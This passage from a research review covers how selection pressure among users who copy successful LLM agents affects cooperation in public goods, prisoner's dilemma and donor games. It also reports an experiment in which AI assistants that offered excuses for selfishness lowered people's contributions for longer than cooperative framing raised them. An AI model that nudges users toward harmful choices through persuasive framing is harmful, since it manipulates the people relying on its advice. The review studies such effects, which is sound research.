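| Stock | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Stock | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

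In groups of 64, selfish users dominate all three games and welfare is poor. The threshold game's higher score of 23 per cent is an effect of the scale. The worst result in that game is falling one contributor short, which wastes everyone's contributions, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24 per cent. The equivalent score for a group of four is 14 per cent, so the 57 per cent in the table is a real improvement on nobody contributing.

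The 11 per cent of users who are collective in the large public goods groups are weak evidence that collective and selfish users can coexist. In every generation, each user has a 0.25 per cent chance of changing attitude at random, and the same chance of changing model, so no choice can disappear for good. GPT users account for eight of those 11 percentage points. Since selfish GPT users dominate the pool, this is what one would expect if random changes kept turning some of them into collective users. Collective users also lose little by staying collective, because their assistants mostly stop contributing when few others contribute.

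### Why small groups help

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. By chance, some small groups consist entirely of collective agents, and if these groups earn far more than the rest, other users copy their members. If 40 per cent of agents are collective, an agent in a group of four has three collective partners about 6 per cent of the time, while an agent in a group of 64 almost never has 63 collective partners.

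The collective programs can do better than the selfish ones only because they respond to one another. Random grouping can't fully explain their advantage, because it gives collective and selfish users the same partners on average. An agent that always contributed would therefore earn less than one that never did, whether in groups of four or 64.

Consider an agent that contributes in the first round, and after that only if all of its co-players contributed in the round before. Among the simple rules that Willis and colleagues used for comparison, this one was closest to Gemini's collective programs. Suppose every other user has either this agent or one that never contributes. In a group of four, with 20 rounds and a productivity of 2:

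- If all three partners follow the rule, an agent earns 40 by following it too and 21.5 by free-riding.
- If any partner free-rides, following the rule costs 0.5 in the first round, and then nobody contributes.

With a share x of users following the rule, it pays on average when

18.5x³ > 0.5(1 − x³),

so x must be above 30 per cent. The same calculation for groups of 64 requires more than 95 per cent.

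Collective agents do worse with a more forgiving rule. If they keep contributing as long as half of the group does, like GPT's typical program, an agent that never contributes earns more than they do, whatever the mix of agents. The results for groups of four are consistent with this, as Gemini's collective version kept 17 per cent of the users, Claude's 13 per cent and GPT's 9 per cent. But the actual programs vary a lot, and the selfish ones sometimes contribute, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

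This is also consistent with a check by Willis and colleagues, who raised the number of games per generation from four to 16, which evens out each user's luck with partners. Cooperation should have declined if it had depended on that luck, but in public goods groups of four, the collective share stayed at 40 per cent and welfare fell only from 65 to 63 per cent.

The strength of selection mattered much more. In public goods groups of four, when users responded a quarter as strongly to differences in payoff, 53 per cent ended up collective and welfare was 71 per cent. When they responded four times as strongly, the figures fell to 18 and 49 per cent. In groups of 64, welfare was 19 per cent under weak selection and 1 per cent under strong selection.

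In the stock game with groups of four, by contrast, strong selection raised welfare from 91 to 94 per cent even though it cut the collective share from 56 to 12 per cent. Welfare rose because 87 per cent of users ended up with the selfish version of Gemini, which maintains the stock well in small groups. Cooperation there didn't depend on other-regarding instructions.

Keeping groups small doesn't help cooperation if the whole population is a single group, because users can then copy only members of that group, and whoever contributes least always earns most. In the simulated selection by Huynh and colleagues, with groups of six, the lowest contributor lost its advantage at moderate and high risk once the population reached seven or eight. But which model won depended on which models were included, and the result did not hold under weak selection.

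### Selection when agents meet in pairs

Reciprocity should work best between two players, since an agent can respond directly to the partner that exploited it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Each player earned 3 per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, a standard model of selection in which agents that earn more are more likely to be copied in place of a randomly chosen agent. Each run ended when only one of the three attitudes was left.

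When runs started with equal numbers of each attitude, only 4 to 19 per cent ended with all agents aggressive, depending on the model and the style of prompt. Without selection, the figure would be 33 per cent. The payoffs for ChatGPT-4o with the basic prompt show why. An aggressive agent earned 2.09 per round against a cooperative agent, which earned 1.55, but two cooperative agents playing each other earned 3 each.

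That advantage depends on meeting other cooperators. When eight of the 12 agents are aggressive, agents with each of the three attitudes earn almost exactly the same total under the same payoffs. Two-thirds of the runs that started from this mix ended in aggression, the share expected by chance.

Mistakes also helped aggressive agents. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, 15 to 37 per cent of runs that started with equal numbers of each type of agent ended in aggression. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes make exploitation harder to detect, because an agent cannot be sure that a partner defected on purpose.

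Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), again using three styles of prompt for each. When runs had no noise and started with equal numbers of each attitude, cooperation was the most common end state in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude was the most common in the other two. With noise and an aggressive majority at the start, 52 to 77 per cent of runs ended in aggression, though most combinations were below the 67 per cent expected by chance.

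Aggressive end states can differ greatly in how much the agents cooperate. One style of prompt asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of aggressive end states from 2 to 23 per cent when the attitudes started out equal. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such refinement may make aggression more viable. But the refined aggressive agents earned 2.43 per round against each other, up from 1.00, so they had become more successful largely by cooperating more. A population of them would be far better off than one of the original agents.

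GPT-5.4 Mini was tested both here and in the simulation with 512 users. Here it played in pairs, and with the basic prompt only 2 per cent of its runs that started from equal numbers ended in aggression. In the simulation, which used public goods groups of 64, its selfish version took over most of the pool. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a model's record in two-player games is a poor guide to how selection will affect it in a large group.

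### Generations of agents in a donor game

Agents can also sanction an individual they have never met if they know how it has treated others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with 12 agents that all ran the same model. In each round, a donor gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but the donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

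After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents stay on. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. Vallinder and Hughes say this could represent users who switch agents because theirs do worse than other people's, or developers who replace underperforming agents.

Over ten generations, average resources rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. Claude's success depended on how generous the first generation was. In the three runs where cooperation grew, that generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs where cooperation did not grow.

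Selection may explain only part of the rise. The more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and in two of GPT-4o's. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The trend could come partly from how each model rewrites advice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this by adding a condition without selection, which shows how strategies drift on their own.

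Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. With this option, Claude agents ended up richer, Gemini agents much poorer, and GPT-4o agents about the same. Gemini agents punished in 14.3 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.7 per cent, and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent, which is about four punishments across all five runs. If the option helped Claude agents, it must have done so mainly as a threat. Their gain could also be due to chance, because Claude's results varied widely between runs.

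Cooperation also depended on how much donors knew about others' past behaviour. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the small gains among Gemini agents disappeared. Assistants on an anonymous shared service would have even less information about each other's past behaviour.

### What could change the outcome

The simulation with 512 users leaves out several factors that might protect cooperation. Willis and colleagues name brand loyalty, switching costs, and anything users value besides payoff, but have not tested them.

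Users may care about others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed, and groups avoided a collective loss more often when members chose or programmed agents to act for them. Many users might therefore begin with collective instructions, but they might drop them after seeing a free-rider's user do better. Even if users judged assistants by others' payoffs, as Wang and Szolnoki's agents do, contributing would spread only at a productivity above half the group size. For a group of 64 that threshold is 32, while the simulated game has a productivity of 2. The threshold applies to agents that always contribute, so caring users with reciprocating assistants might do better.

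Developers could make collective behaviour the default through training or a model's standing instructions, and Willis and colleagues suggest testing both. The nearest evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where the starting mix of agents mattered. With ChatGPT-4o and the basic prompt, aggressive end states rose from 14 to 66 per cent when the initial share of aggressive agents doubled. A collective default could help by making the starting mix more collective, if most users left it alone. In large groups it would have to be nearly universal, at least if the agents reciprocate as strictly as in the example above.

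A default could also influence users themselves. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, gave AI assistants to people playing a collective-risk game in small groups. Assistants that argued for cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after a few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for selfishness lowered contributions by more, and for much longer. The 1,283 participants made their own decisions, so the experiment tested the effect of assistants' advice, not how assistants act on a user's behalf. The results suggest that a selfish default could reduce cooperation more than a collective default would increase it.

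Switching costs would slow the spread of selfish instructions. The closest test is the run with weak selection, where 23 per cent of users in large public goods groups were still collective, but the groups reached only 19 per cent of possible welfare. A fixed cost might work differently, since it would stop users from switching over small differences in earnings but not over large ones. However, even if users kept their instructions, cooperation would break down once reciprocating assistants met enough free-riders and stopped contributing.

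Matching similar agents looks more promising, at least for small groups. In the example with the strict rule, an agent does better by following the rule if each of its three partners follows it with a probability above 30 per cent. If collective users mostly met one another, their agents could meet that condition while such users were still rare in the population. Willis and colleagues used only random groups, but grouping similar agents produced cooperation among the reinforcement learners in Cleanup. Huynh and colleagues cite a related experiment with language models, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Celiktemel and colleagues. Prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed, but stayed prosocial when groups competed.

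Of the possible changes, new rules for the game have the best support from tests with selection. Repetition, mediators and contracts all sustained cooperation under selection in simulations by Tewolde and colleagues, though only in groups of two or three. Early results in these simulations can also mislead users. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest after users had moved to the more successful models.
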